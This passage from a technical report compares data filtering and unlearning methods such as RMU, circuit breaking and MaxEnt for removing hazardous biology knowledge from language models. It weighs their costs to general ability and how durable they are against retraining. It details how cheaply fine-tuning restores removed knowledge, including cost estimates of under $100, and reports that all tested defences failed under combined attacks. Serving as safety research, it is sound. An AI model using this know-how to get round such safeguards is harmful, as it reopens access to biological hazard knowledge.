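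Anthropic's filter is not in the table because the team did not publish the MMLU accuracies needed to calculate a share. The filter removed 33% of the above-chance score on hazardous questions, less than most of the methods listed.

Sampling error also prevents a fine ranking. If the scores before and after are independent, the 95% margin on an MMLU loss is a little over one point. That is 6% of the above-chance score for the unfiltered 6.9-billion-weight model, which started 20 points above guessing, and 3.5% for Zephyr-7B, which started 33 points above. The strong filter's loss could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%, and the weak filter's effect could be anywhere from a 5% gain to a 6% loss. These ranges don't include the variation between training runs, which nobody measured for these filters.

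The different starting scores also affect the ranking directly. RMU lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.7 points lost to the strong filter. As a share of what each model knew, however, the loss from the filter was twice as large. Shares are the better measure if a filter removes a similar fraction of any model's knowledge, but that may not hold, because a stronger model might learn the same facts from the documents that remain.

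The RMU results also benefited from tuning. Li and colleagues could try many settings on a finished model and report one that removed hazardous knowledge with little damage to MMLU scores. O'Brien and colleagues had to repeat some or all of pretraining for every filter, and they report general scores for only four combinations. With as many attempts, they might have found a filter that removed as much knowledge with less damage to other capabilities.

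### Why the removal figures are hard to compare

The hazardous biology column is less comparable than the MMLU column. RMU's figures come from the full question set, and a model can answer some of those questions from cues in the choices. The corrected versions of the question set remove much of this advantage, but Li and colleagues published before those versions existed.

The strong filter's measured effect depends heavily on the question format. With the choices visible, the filter removed 42% of the above-chance score, which suggests that the model kept more than half of its hazardous knowledge. With the choices hidden, the same model scored 24.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The starting score on the hidden-choice test was closer to chance, only 11 points above it, so the uncertainty is about a third of that margin. Even so, a model that kept more than half of the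 original knowledge would be expected to score about 31.5%, well above the measured score.

A likely reason is that a filtered model can still read the answers normally and use any cues in them. RMU disrupts how the model processes text on the hazardous subject, so the model may lose the ability to use those cues along with the knowledge. If so, a standard multiple-choice test overstates how much knowledge unlearning removes. Hiding the choices shows that the strong filter removes essentially all of the hazardous knowledge, with an 8.6% loss on MMLU. This makes it similar to RMU in the second laboratory.

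### Comparisons on one model

Experiments that start from the same architecture and training data avoid most of these problems. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which they chose because earlier tests had found it the unlearning method most resistant to further training. Circuit breaking leaves the original weights in place and trains small adapters at several layers, in this case six layers spread through the network. Let h₀ be the original model's activations on a piece of text and h the activations with the adapters. On benign text, the training keeps h close to h₀. On hazardous text, it turns h until it is at right angles to h₀, so that

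(h · h₀) ÷ (‖h‖ × ‖h₀‖) = 0

The dot denotes the dot product, which measures how far two vectors point the same way. The ratio is 1 when the direction has not changed and 0 when the vectors are at right angles. At right angles, the information is no longer in the direction that later layers were trained to use. RMU has a similar purpose but moves the activations for all hazardous text towards one random vector at one layer, whereas circuit breaking allows any direction at right angles to the original.

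The team also tested a version with latent adversarial training. While the adapters train, an algorithm searches for changes to the activations that would bring the unwanted answers back, and the adapters learn to withstand them. Overall the two versions performed about equally well, though the adversarially trained one tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

On general tests, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking had "similarly minor effects". Circuit breaking removed somewhat more of the hazardous biology knowledge when the answer choices were visible, and filtering removed somewhat more when they were hidden. We would expect this if unlearning also disrupts the model's use of cues in the choices, but the experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

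The comparison is strong evidence against a large difference in how much the two methods harm other capabilities, because both used the same data, architecture and tests, but it does not rule out a small one. The team counts the strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU as minor, so two methods with "similar" effects could still differ by a point or more. The comparison also provides little evidence about neighbouring subjects such as virology, where RMU did the most damage.

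Roland and colleagues, who developed GRAM, made a second comparison with an unlearning method called MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in text on the removed subject. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token the model could produce, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally probable. A second training term preserves normal predictions on other text, and the team tuned the balance between the two terms separately for each combination of removed subjects.

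At 800 million weights, filtering gave an average compute ratio of 0.99 on general text. Filtering and MaxEnt both made the model much worse at predicting text on the removed subjects, but a small amount of further training mostly reversed MaxEnt's effect. Roland and colleagues ranked MaxEnt last of the methods they compared at this size.

They report fuller results for their small models trained on children's stories. Scores are compute ratios, so a score of 1 means the model is as good as the unfiltered one. The last column shows the results after brief training on the removed topics.

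| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Filtering and MaxEnt had the same average score on general stories, but MaxEnt's 90% interval was wider (±0.07 versus ±0.015), so the damage from unlearning was less predictable from run to run, or at least harder to measure. The methods differed more clearly after retraining, which closed 89% of MaxEnt's gap with the unfiltered model on the removed topics, compared with 41% of filtering's and 38% of GRAM's.

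Unlearning did not clearly reduce general ability more than filtering did in either comparison, even though circuit breaking and MaxEnt work differently and the models differed in size by a factor of more than 200. However, children's stories about aliens are a poor substitute for hazardous biology, and MaxEnt is only one unlearning method.

### How easily removed knowledge returns

Even when unlearning and filtering cause a similar loss in other capabilities, they differ in how much protection they provide. That protection depends on how long the removal lasts under further training. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and some companies let customers do so through an interface.

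The effect of circuit breaking faded rapidly when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. A hospital or software company that trains an unlearned model on its own harmless documents could therefore restore the hazardous knowledge without intending to, and might not notice.

O'Brien and colleagues also found the filtered models more than ten times as resistant to deliberate retraining as the unlearned models. They trained the filtered models on up to about 300 million tokens of text from the removed domain, over 10,000 steps. That is only 0.06% of the amount of text used in pretraining. The team acknowledges that it is not very large in absolute terms, since someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

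Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing to undoing a filter. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in one of these models would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expertise. They also say that how the effort spent on a dataset relates to its effect is poorly understood. If this is right, filtering protects best against people who lack both the text and the knowledge to assemble it.

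Rathi and Radford compared RMU with three kinds of filtering on medical knowledge. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many.

How badly a model does immediately after removal is a poor guide to how much it has forgotten. Before retraining, the RMU model was much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text, which made RMU look like the most thorough method. Once retraining began, the RMU model's loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

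Document filtering outperforms unlearning by a factor of only 1.5 here, while O'Brien and colleagues found a factor of more than ten. The studies differ in subject, unlearning method and measure, so the factors aren't directly comparable. The thoroughness of the filters probably matters too. Rathi and Radford's document filter left medical passages in many documents, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much. If thoroughness explains the difference, a developer who filters whole documents would have to give up more harmless text to get lasting removal. Token removal partly avoids this tradeoff, since it was the most durable method in Rathi and Radford's test and caused only a slight loss in biology.

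In an earlier test, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the right answers to WMDP questions from the activations of models unlearned with CUT. They trained on half of the questions and tested on the rest. At every layer, the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, so the team concluded that CUT had substantially altered the knowledge and not merely hidden it. But CUT and RMU change weights in only three layers, so most of what the model learned in pretraining is still in the others. Retraining may only need to restore access to that knowledge, which would explain why knowledge the classifiers could barely detect returned so quickly.

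Filtering does not guarantee durability either. Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered protein models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest models, with 3 billion weights, restoring predictions of hidden amino acids cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. Restoring predictions of the effects of mutations took about a third as much computation. At the same price per operation, restoring the 650-million-weight model's predictions of hidden amino acids cost about $15.

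Suitable data are much easier to get in this case because public databases contain the viral proteins with their labels. A developer of a protein model therefore can't rely on a data shortage like the one that may protect a filtered language model. The filter barely reduces non-viral performance, but it also gives little protection against a user with modest resources.

Retraining filtered models with 650 million weights until their viral performance recovered raised their loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. Filtering had changed that loss by no more than 0.008 nats. Retraining a filtered model for legitimate work on viruses could therefore reduce its general ability more than the filtering did, though both effects are small.

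It is unclear whether removal becomes more durable as models get larger. In Rathi and Radford's series, larger models needed less retraining to recover the knowledge, as a proportion of their pretraining compute, and this proportion fell faster for RMU than for the filters. In the protein series, the proportion rose with size. Some of this difference may be because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while every protein model trained on the same amount of data. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models recovered less from a fixed amount of retraining, but that amount was also a smaller share of the data those models had seen.

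Durability matters less when a company keeps the weights private. Li and colleagues objected to filtering because users might restore hazardous knowledge through a company's fine-tuning service. The company could apply unlearning to each customer's fine-tuned model before anyone uses it, whereas filtering data before pretraining can't remove knowledge added later. Each round of unlearning might do some further damage to neighbouring subjects, so a company with many customers would need to test each customer's model after unlearning, as well as the original.

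### Paying for durability

Researchers have tried to make unlearning last longer by training models against simulated attempts to restore the removed knowledge, as in a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it needs a lot of computing and is hard to get working. They also cite two earlier studies in which TAR still struggled to resist retraining, made models less fluent and damaged capabilities it was not aimed at.

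Distillation instead requires more computing, because it trains a new model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). If developers first unlearn the hazardous knowledge in the teacher, its outputs on that subject contain little for the student to learn. The teacher's weights may still hold recoverable knowledge, but the student starts from fresh weights rather than a copy of the teacher's.

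Lee and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by distilling an unlearned model into a student. According to Rathi and Radford, the student could match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept for robust removal, with models of up to 500 million weights and at most 500 steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues used 20 times as many steps to test their own filtered models, so the results don't show that distillation would withstand retraining for as long as filtering did.

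The compute required depends on the size of the student and the amount of text. A full-size student trained on as much text as its teacher would take about a third more compute than the teacher's pretraining, because the teacher also has to process every token. Including the teacher's pretraining, the total would be about 2.3 times the compute of one ordinary run, while the filters of O'Brien and colleagues added less than 1%.

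This makes distillation a poor substitute for filtering when a model has not yet been pretrained. It is more attractive when a developer has already pretrained a model on unfiltered data, or plans to distil a smaller version for release anyway. In the second case, unlearning would be almost the only extra step. In either case, the student learns from the teacher after unlearning, so it would probably inherit the loss of virology or computer security knowledge that unlearning caused. Distillation makes the removal of hazardous knowledge more durable, and is likely to make this unintended loss more durable too.

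A less demanding option is to combine filtering with circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues found that the combination resisted prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone did. It also resisted direct manipulation of the activations better, and it performed about as well as the separate methods on their other tests. They conclude that using both may protect against a wider range of attacks, although the circuit-breaking part would remain vulnerable to further training.

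### Information supplied in the prompt

The test with paper abstracts showed that filtered models can still use hazardous information in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could retrieve such text itself, so even permanent removal would not stop it from using published papers.

How much this weakens the safeguard depends on how much the model helps beyond the search tool itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could find the paper without the model, so the model would give limited extra help. Their test supports this only for looking up a fact. A model that could combine many papers into a plan would help more. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models are too weak to show how well a much larger filtered model would do that.

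Circuit breaking closes part of this gap because it impairs the model's use of supplied text. But when the researchers both retrained the models on the removed domain and supplied the relevant text, every defence they tested failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.
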